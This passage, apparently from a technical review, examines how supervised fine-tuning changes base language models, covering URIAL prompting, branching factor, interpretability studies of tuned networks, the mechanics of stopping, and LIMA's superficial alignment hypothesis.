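Stopping is an extreme case because a 250-token answer that ends in EOS contains that token only once, at 0.4% of its positions. Suppose the base model's top choice matches the tuned model's token at 194 of the other 249 positions, and its top three include that token at 230. The table shows that where the base model ranks EOS has little effect on the overall rates.

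| Base rank of EOS | Unshifted | In the top three | Base model under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 92.4% | Stops |
| 3 | 77.6% | 92.4% | Keeps writing |
| 500 | 77.6% | 92.0% | Keeps writing |

A base model that always stops at the end of an answer would get almost the same score as one that never does. The middle row matches the Lima example, where EOS ranked third. Lin and colleagues would call that position marginal, but greedy decoding did not stop there.

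The comparison also ends with the tuned model's last token, so it misses anything the base model would have written after that point. This could be a loop or another question, which is one of the four failures that Lin and colleagues list.

Lin and colleagues don't say whether the percentages include EOS, the end-of-text token. They probably do, because the online demos by AI2, the research institute where most of the team worked, list EOS as the last token of Llama-2-chat's and Mistral-Instruct's answers. But the paper gives no separate result for EOS, and its contribution is too small to recover from the average.

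Even a separate result would be hard to interpret, because the two models used different templates. The tuned model used its official chat template. The base model used a Markdown-style template that put three backticks, the usual mark for a block of code, before the answer. Such an answer would naturally end with three more backticks, so EOS could rank low in the base model's predictions even when the model gives a high probability to ending the answer.

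The growing agreement later in the answers doesn't show whether the base model can predict where an answer should end, either. Answers differ in length, so most answers that reach the 200th token, for example, are still in the middle of a sentence there. A better test would give both models the same template and add up the probabilities of every way to end the answer, including EOS, closing marks and the heading of a new question. If the base model can predict where the answer should end, its total should be higher there than after earlier sentences.

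### Three examples instead of training

If tuning mainly changes the style and opening of an answer, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this with *URIAL*, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing general instructions and three questions with answers. One answer politely refuses to help with torture, one describes how a detective can question a suspect lawfully, and one lists sources of renewable energy. All three answers start with a greeting or an apology, and the two longer ones continue with a numbered list and a closing summary.

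The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for answers to 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers for six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna), 4.47 (Llama-2-chat) |
| Mistral-7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-Instruct) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama-2-chat) |

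Two of the three base models did better with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Human raters compared 100 pairs of answers and called most of them ties, preferring Mistral with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and Mistral-Instruct in 8.9%. A later comparison on AI2's code page for URIAL showed a smaller gap. Against Mistral-Instruct, URIAL won 31.9% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 29.2%, but did slightly worse on accuracy.

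The style of the examples in the prompt seems to matter a lot. Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 and wrote 87 words on average with ordinary, plainly written examples, compared with 4.33 and 200 words with URIAL. A prompt can therefore set answer length, as SFT data does.

URIAL doesn't show that a base model can stop by itself. As with the solved examples for BBH, the natural continuation after the answer is another question, and the prompt's headings let software cut the output there. Lin and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty to the base models, so the results don't come from the prompt alone.

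### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Tuned, second answer |
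|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL was ahead only on the first answers of Llama-2-70B and the older Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The newer tuned models were far ahead, especially on the second answer. Their developers had fine-tuned them on large amounts of data, often with preference tuning as well, so this comparison is between three examples and a full training programme.

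Part of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the newer Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the base model did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. These results resemble those of the hand-written rules, which also penalized repeated tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the three examples. The scores are for first answers.

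| Prompt | Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers from unrelated categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples, just as response tuning came close to ordinary SFT. Questions alone made the models worse, perhaps because they make the prompt look like an exam sheet. Matching each answer to its question mattered more with six examples, where complete examples scored 7.43 and 7.81, compared with 7.02 and 6.98 for answers alone.

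The fairest comparison uses the same examples for prompting and SFT. For Mistral, the two methods scored about the same on first answers with up to 50 examples, but with more examples SFT kept improving while prompting levelled off. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt.

SFT was clearly better than prompting with examples on second answers. Each example contained only one question and answer, yet SFT on them improved the second answer, while adding more of them to the prompt made it worse than the base model's. Prompting did poorly partly because the examples had no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the official tuned version.

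These results support the claim that SFT on a few dozen examples brings out behaviour the base model already has, since a prompt can bring it out too, but not the stronger claim that SFT does nothing more than a good prompt. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) is closer to Lin and colleagues' view. It reports that prompting imitates tuned models surprisingly well, and that tuning captures the useful part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

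### The branching factor

Base ranks describe a single greedy answer, but a base model can also write many others. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many next tokens remain plausible as a model writes. They start from the *entropy* of the output, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more texts:

$$H(Y_{1:N} \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

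The *branching factor* converts this into a number of choices per token, where *N* is the length of the output:

$$B(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

A model that always chose among four equally probable tokens would have a branching factor of 4. For a single step, the probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in the Lima example give a branching factor of 2.80, while 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give 1.17.

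There are too many possible texts to compute the entropy exactly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. They used nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, which removes the least probable tokens before the calculation. For short outputs, they computed the entropy at every step. For long ones, they averaged the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer.

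The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. The gap was widest at the beginning, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. This helps explain why decoding settings matter less for tuned models. On science and mathematics questions, looser sampling lowered the Llama-3-70B base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

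The branching factor tended to fall as the text got longer, in base and tuned models alike, even when the prompt was random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then usually fell again as the model continued. So tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early drop steeper, but output also becomes more predictable as the context fills with the model's own text.

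This gives another reason why Lin and colleagues found fewer shifts later in the answers. When only one continuation is plausible, the base and tuned models will usually both predict it, even if tuning has changed other predictions.

Repetition can also lower the branching factor. Once a loop leaves nucleus sampling only one token to choose from, the branching factor stays at 1 until the loop ends. Base models that loop or run on therefore have a lower average, which could make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. Here too, stopping has little effect on the average, because EOS is only one of the *N* steps.

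The measure also counts tokens rather than meanings. Lake, Choi and Durrett found that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing unhelpful text and from longer answers that combine information from several base-model answers. An answer can therefore contain more information even when the choice of words is narrower.

### SFT and DPO as causes of narrower output

Yang and colleagues used OLMo-2 to separate the effects of the training stages, because its developers published the intermediate models. After SFT, these models went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a form of preference tuning that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how much each stage reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task.

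| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT had the larger effect in the smaller model and DPO in the larger one. In another set of published models, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42%, from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and so did PPO, a reinforcement learning method often used for preference tuning. This further drop was smaller with a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new judgements on the model's latest answers.

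SFT was thus the main cause in two cases out of three. It is impossible to tell whether the exception is due to the 13B model's size or its training recipe, because there are so few models and each had different training data and settings. Even a moderate reduction has a large effect over a whole text. By the definition above, a drop from 4.05 to 2.35 makes the effective number of 20-token continuations about 53,000 times smaller.

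### Nudging

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning works mainly by making a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", more probable, and that these lead into predictable text the base model could already write. They tested this with *nudging*, a method developed earlier by other researchers. The Llama-3-70B base model writes the answer, but whenever its most probable token has a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplies one word before the base model continues.

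Most of the nudges came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell after them. The base model's parameters never changed, so it must already have been able to write predictable text of this kind once given a suitable beginning. The small tuned model probably contributed little knowledge, since the base model was almost nine times its size and wrote most of the text.

It is less clear that the style of the added words caused the drop. The software used the tuned model at the points where the base model was least certain, so it removed some of the widest choices by design. The branching factor also tends to fall as text gets longer. A useful control would use another base model to supply the words at the same points. If the branching factor fell just as far, the drop wouldn't depend on the words coming from a tuned model.

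Nudging also doesn't show how the base model would end its answers. If the base model is uncertain whether to stop or add another sentence, its top token may have a low probability, and the tuned model then chooses. The tuned model could therefore be the reason an answer ends cleanly, even if the base model wrote nearly everything before the ending.

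## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Token comparisons and nudging use only a model's output probabilities. Researchers have also compared the insides of networks before and after SFT, to find out whether it builds new mechanisms or adjusts those learned in pretraining. Inside a language model, every token has an *activation*, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Each layer's attention heads draw different information from the earlier tokens and add it to the activation. *Feed-forward layers* then transform each token's activation separately. A *feature* is a direction in these activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a request for a summary.

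### Attention to the instruction

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version. They measured how much each token of the prompt influences each token of the response. The importance of prompt token *xₙ* for response token *yₘ* is the probability that *yₘ* loses when *xₙ* is missing from the context *Zₘ*:

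$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_m \text{ without } x_n)$$

The estimates come from gradients, so they measure how much each prompt token influences the output, not how much attention weight it receives. A token's density, calculated from these estimates, is higher when the token strongly influences many parts of the response. The table shows the average density of the words that state the instruction.

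| Test prompts | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Instruction words had more influence in Vicuna than in LLaMA. But when Vicuna failed to follow an instruction, its density was no higher than LLaMA's average, except on LIMA, where it was 0.01 higher. The gap between the models may therefore mostly reflect how often each one follows instructions. Wu and colleagues also measured each model on its own responses. In one example, both models began by repeating an email they were supposed to analyse, but only Vicuna went on to analyse it. Scoring both models on the same response would show whether Vicuna uses the instruction differently or just writes different text.

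The base model's attention already responds to instructions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared attention on plain sentences with attention on the same sentences preceded by an instruction. The instruction changed the attention pattern in LLaMA as well as in the tuned models Alpaca and Vicuna. The effect shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the tuned models.

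*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the 20 attention heads that contributed most to conveying the task when the prompt gave examples with the 20 that contributed most when it gave an instruction. The two sets shared only four to seven heads. In the base models, the heads used only for instructions were several layers deeper than those used for examples. In the tuned models, both sets were at about the same depth, and the heads used for examples had not changed. Tuning therefore seems to leave the heads used for examples alone and mainly change those used for instructions, which would help explain why a few examples work so well with a base model.

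Wu and colleagues also listed the word pairs that each head connects most strongly. They took 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and found the heads whose number of pairs containing these verbs changed after fine-tuning. In the first eight layers, 66% of those heads gained pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. The figures for Mistral were 69% and 53%. Deeper layers showed no significant difference in either model family.

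Wu and colleagues found the main directions in each feed-forward layer's weights and had ChatGPT describe the words closest to each direction. From LLaMA to Vicuna, the share of directions useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The shares related to grammar, meaning, word structure and sound stayed about the same, so Wu and colleagues describe the change as a slight rotation of existing knowledge towards users' tasks. That description goes further than the evidence, because counting labels doesn't measure rotation, and shifts of one or two percentage points could partly come from ChatGPT's labelling.

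*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Ni and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that rotation matters. They added a penalty to SFT for rotating the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices. Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics with this penalty had a better balance between performance on the training task and on other tasks than models trained with ordinary SFT. Some of the rotation in ordinary SFT is therefore probably unnecessary for the new task and harmful to other tasks.

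### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had only SFT. One of its measures, *centered kernel alignment*, is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated. For the largest OLMo2 model, it stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the average activations of the base and SFT versions was below 1 for most of the network but passed 12 in the last five layers. Activations also grow steeply near the end of both versions, which may explain part of that increase.

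This doesn't mean SFT acts mainly on the last layers, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so small differences can accumulate. The last layers also turn activations into a choice of token, so any change in that choice has to appear there, even if it began earlier. When Zhao and colleagues did their own fine-tuning, the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model changed most in the final layer, but only about twice as much as in the early layers.

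Two further experiments addressed cause more directly. The first swapped blocks of layers between a base model and its SFT version. This changed the 13-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 0.003, too little to show which layers matter. The second trained only some of the layers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using *LoRA*, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training one of the inner fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model gave a score of 37.5%, compared with 28% for training every layer. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. For school mathematics, at least, the layers that change most are not the best ones to train.

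Chopra also found the largest changes in late layers, using Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe further SFT on narrow tasks and can't show how a base model becomes an assistant. Chopra compared activations before and after this training using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

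| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The features change a lot even though the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96. That similarity corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% of the new activation's length. A feature is inactive until the activation passes a threshold, so a moderate change in direction can switch many features on or off. Some of the difference may also come from the autoencoder, which learned its dictionary from the original model and may describe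 the new activations less well.

Chopra reports that refusals were the only task for which training altered more features in layer 7 (30) than in layer 22 (10). The method lists ten altered features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, which is weak evidence for treating refusals as a special case.

### Features that only the tuned model uses

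A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from one model. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for two, such as a base model and its chat version. For each input, it gives feature *j* one strength *fⱼ* that applies to both models, but it learns a separate direction *dⱼ* for each:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

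A feature looks like something that tuning added if its direction for the base model has length zero, because it then contributes nothing to the description of that model. Early crosscoders had many of these chat-only features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most of the chat-only features in their own test were artefacts.

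The fault was in a penalty on the lengths of the directions, which keeps the description simple. As a simplified example, suppose a feature has true strength *s* in one model, and the crosscoder is trained to find the length *a* that minimises (*s* − *a*)² + 0.4*a*. The best length is *s* − 0.2, or zero if *s* is below 0.2. A feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model then gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, although both models have it. A second artefact arises when the base model represents the same concept through a different combination of features, because the penalty is the same for both combinations.

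To detect both, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the older type of crosscoder failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, and most of its chat-only features passed.

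These features affect the output. Minder and colleagues added the chat versions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones. Of the 3,176 most chat-specific features in the new crosscoder, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap there, but only 59% over the whole response, so these features leave out much of what tuning changed.

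Many of the features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user, to different reasons to refuse, and to requests for a particular response length.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. This is partly expected, because the base model had little reason to learn what those tokens mean. But the tokens also strongly influence the chat model's predictions. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as when they used the more specific half of the features. The chat model apparently gathers much of the information it uses about the request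 at these tokens, which would help explain why tuned models depend so heavily on the right template.

A chat-only feature may predate tuning. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Their result also comes from one layer of one small model, whose chat version had preference tuning as well as SFT.

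### How tuned models handle repeated words

The studies described so far concern instruction following in general, but Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested something closer to repetition loops. They showed 15 models a series of nouns to classify as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and how much this difference had risen since the word's first appearance. In a second task, the models completed sentences that all had the same missing word.

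| Change from first to fourth appearance | Seven base models | Eight tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Living or nonliving | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 |
| Missing word | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 |

A rise of 5.04 makes the correct answer about 150 times as probable relative to the wrong one. The base models gained as much with 15 words between appearances as with one, while most tuned models gained less at longer distances. The base Qwen2.5 models gained between 5.2 and 5.6 at every size. The tuned version gained 3.78 at 1.5 billion parameters but lost 4.14 at 14 billion, so repetition made the correct answer less probable relative to the wrong one in the largest model.

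Ren and Wang then removed the earlier answers from the text but left the repeated words. The average gain in the base models fell to 0.70, so most of the original effect came from having the earlier answer available to copy. In the tuned models, repetition now lowered the score by 2.36 on average.

They also switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier copies of a word best predicted the gain. In Llama 3, this cut the base model's gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads cut it only to 6.12. The tuned model's gain barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. The ten heads therefore help the base model reuse earlier answers. The tuned model can still attend to earlier copies, but this no longer has much effect on what it chooses.

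Weaker copying is one way SFT could reduce loops, and these results make that explanation more plausible. They don't establish it, because the test covered only single-word choices, which can't contain loops. Most of the tuned models also had preference tuning. Mistral-Instruct may be an exception, since its first version had only SFT. Its score fell by 1.63, while the base model's rose by 5.34. If Ren and Wang used that version, SFT alone can produce the effect. Only the tuned models received a chat template, which makes each word a new request instead of the next line in a list, so some of the difference may come from the format.

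Similarly, Eberstadt (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* that, in conversation, tuned models reuse more of the previous speaker's grammatical constructions than base models do, but only because their responses contain more constructions. Among responses with the same number of constructions, the odds of reusing a given one were about 40% lower for tuned models.

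### The choice to stop

Little work seems to exist on what makes a network produce an ending token (EOS), and even less compares a base model with its fine-tuned version at that point. The closest experiment predates today's chat models. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) trained pairs of otherwise identical networks, one with EOS in its training data and one without. Only the networks trained to predict EOS encoded the length of their output so far. When the experimenters made all the networks continue to the correct length, those trained on EOS did worse on texts longer than their training examples. Training a network to predict EOS can therefore create an internal measure of length that fails outside the range it was trained on. This fits the ceiling on answer length in the LongWriter experiment.

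A large language model can also track a length given in the prompt. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three attention heads in layer 18 that attend to the requested sentence length. One is most active early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards and the third at the end, so together they indicate how much is left to write. They help determine when the model ends a sentence, but it may still write another afterwards. This result doesn't show whether SFT created the heads.

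The arithmetic of the final layer suggests how to look for the change. The score of EOS is the product of the last activation *h* and a vector *u* that belongs to the token. If *h′* and *u′* are their values after SFT, the change in the score is

$$z'_{\text{EOS}} - z_{\text{EOS}} = (u' - u)\cdot h \;+\; u'\cdot(h' - h)$$

The first term comes from changing the token's own vector, and the second from changing the activation that the rest of the network produces. SFT can raise the score through either. A newly added turn-end token, like the one in LIMA, starts with an untrained vector, so that vector has to change. The existing vector may be good enough if the token is an EOS that was trained during pretraining.

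Anyone with the weights of both models could compute the two terms at the end of an answer and compare them with their values in the middle of one. If the first term explained most of the rise, SFT would have needed to change little more than one vector to make the model stop. If the second term explained most of it, researchers could find where in the network the signal to stop first appears by replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time.

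## Whether the changes are of degree or of kind

SFT makes a model stop by raising the score of a stop token, whichever part of the network it changes, and that score can rise gradually. Users see a more abrupt change, from a model that writes its own questions and answers them to one that answers the user's question and stops.

In *Intellect*, a reprinted chapter on how humans differ from other animals, Mortimer Adler (2020) distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree if they share a property and one has more of it, like a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Adler calls a difference in kind superficial if a difference in degree causes it. For example, people can walk on ice and swim in water because the same molecules move differently in each.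 He calls a difference in kind radical if no difference in degree explains it.

Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, objected that this makes differences in kind too easy to establish, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Economos also suspected that they depend on how things are described. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but only because nobody defines temperature for one molecule. One therefore has to say which property would be new before asking whether SFT changes a model in kind.

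### Four tests

A change in kind could be defined as an output that the base model could not produce, but that definition is too strict to be much use. Softmax gives every token some probability, so by this definition SFT almost never changes anything in kind. Neither does pretraining, even though it turns a network that outputs random noise into a language model. If an untrained network gives equal probability to 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is still above zero.

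The result changes if the test includes the software that picks the tokens. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) constructed a model that gives EOS a positive probability at every step but always ranks it last. Sampling from all tokens eventually ends the text, but greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling can go on forever because they leave out the lowest-ranked tokens. For such a system, a small rise in the probability of EOS can make stopping possible for the first time. Welleck and colleagues also proposed a version of nucleus sampling that makes stopping possible by always keeping EOS among the candidates.

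A second test is whether any prompt could have made the base model produce the behaviour. This test needs a limit on the prompt's length, because most base models will pass if the prompt contains the full answer and a request to copy it.

The new property could also be a mechanism inside the network. This has to mean more than changed weights, since every SFT run changes those, and the crosscoder studies couldn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that had become active on different inputs. Or the new property could be that people can put the model to a new use. A model becomes a decent assistant when it answers questions instead of responding to each one with more questions, though a stop string can sometimes achieve the same without changing the model.

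The tests disagree even about simple changes:

| Change | Impossible before? | Beyond any prompt? | New mechanism? | New use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns a newly added turn-end token | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only one new vector | Little, if EOS already worked |
| The probability of stopping after an answer rises from 0.05 to 0.95 | No | Depends on the base model | Unknown | Yes |
| The model learns about an event from after its pretraining | No | Yes, unless the prompt describes the event | Perhaps only a stored fact | Yes |

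Of the three changes, only LIMA's turn-end token is an output the base model could not have produced, because the token was not in its vocabulary.

### The probability of stopping

Suppose that after each answer a model stops with probability *p* and otherwise writes and answers another question. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) uses this split between stopping and continuing to train real models. It adds up the probabilities of all the stop tokens at a position and trains the model to match a teacher's total.

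The chance of at least *k* further rounds is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Adding these chances gives the average number of rounds:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^k = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This average is 19 when *p* is 0.05, 1 when *p* is 0.5, and about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. It equals 1 divided by the odds of stopping, so adding *c* to the score for stopping divides the average by *eᶜ*.

| Added to the score | Probability of stopping | Further rounds on average | Greedy decoding |
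|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19 | Never stops |
| 1 | 0.13 | 7.0 | Never stops |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | Never stops |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.95 | Stops at once |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.35 | Stops at once |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.13 | Stops at once |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Stops at once |

A model at the top of the table writes both sides of a conversation for pages, while one at the bottom answers and stops 95 times in 100. They differ only in the added number, which can take any value in between. Under greedy decoding, the behaviour switches when this number passes 2.94 and *p* passes 0.5. This fits Adler's idea of a superficial difference in kind, which depends on a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees", a phrase Economos quotes from Adler's earlier book.

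The way people measure a behaviour can also create a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly but the benchmark records only whether it has passed some value, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the long argument about whether this explains the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blamed the choice of measure, while Du and colleagues found that some tipping points remained with continuous measures. The table therefore shows that stopping could change smoothly during SFT, but finding out whether it does would require measuring *p* at many points in a training run.

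The model in the table is also simpler than a real one, whose *p* varies from prompt to prompt. If *p* is 0.01 for half the prompts and 0.99 for the rest, it still averages 0.5, but the model writes an average of about 50 further rounds per prompt instead of one. Self-reinforcement could increase the number of rounds further, since each round of question and answer may make another more likely.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

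Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, and alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". ("Superficial" doesn't have Adler's technical meaning here.) If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

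Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Because these percentages include ties, they show that LIMA was competitive with some of these models, but not that it usually beat them.

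Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the answers by hand. Half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked. The proportions were similar for 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, with nine excellent answers and four failures. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve its answers, according to ChatGPT's ratings.

All 1,000 of LIMA's SFT examples had a single question and a single answer, so none included a follow-up. In ten test conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the data and fine-tuned the base model again from the start. The new version failed in one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can't have taught a network how conversation works, so most of that ability must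 already have been in the base model. Ten conversations is a small test, but the drop in failures is too large to be explained by luck alone.

LIMA is much weaker evidence about loops, because Zhou and colleagues generated the answers with nucleus sampling and a repetition penalty of 1.2, both of which suppress loops in an untuned model as well. They also didn't report how often any model kept generating text after its answer.

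### The case for a change of degree

Critics complained that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", and Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to fix this with their measure of program length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

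For some tasks, the programs were very short. On GSM8K, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation, and a program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. For translation into French, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on BLEU, a measure of agreement with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Programs can be this short partly because the model helps to decompress them, so a prompt to which the model assigns high probability takes up very little space.

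The smaller Olmo model's high scores on GSM8K depended on pretraining. Its best program scored 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones. Further training made high scores reachable with a much smaller program. The pretrained model needed about 625 kilobytes for its best score, while anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference for the finished model. This may be partly because the finished model had already trained on GSM8K's training examples.

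These lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They also depend heavily on the target. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes before its GSM8K score stopped rising. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. Their measure in effect replaces the question of degree or kind with a scale.

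Experiments that train a small number of parameters give a similar result. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap, which is still a very small part of a network with billions of parameters.

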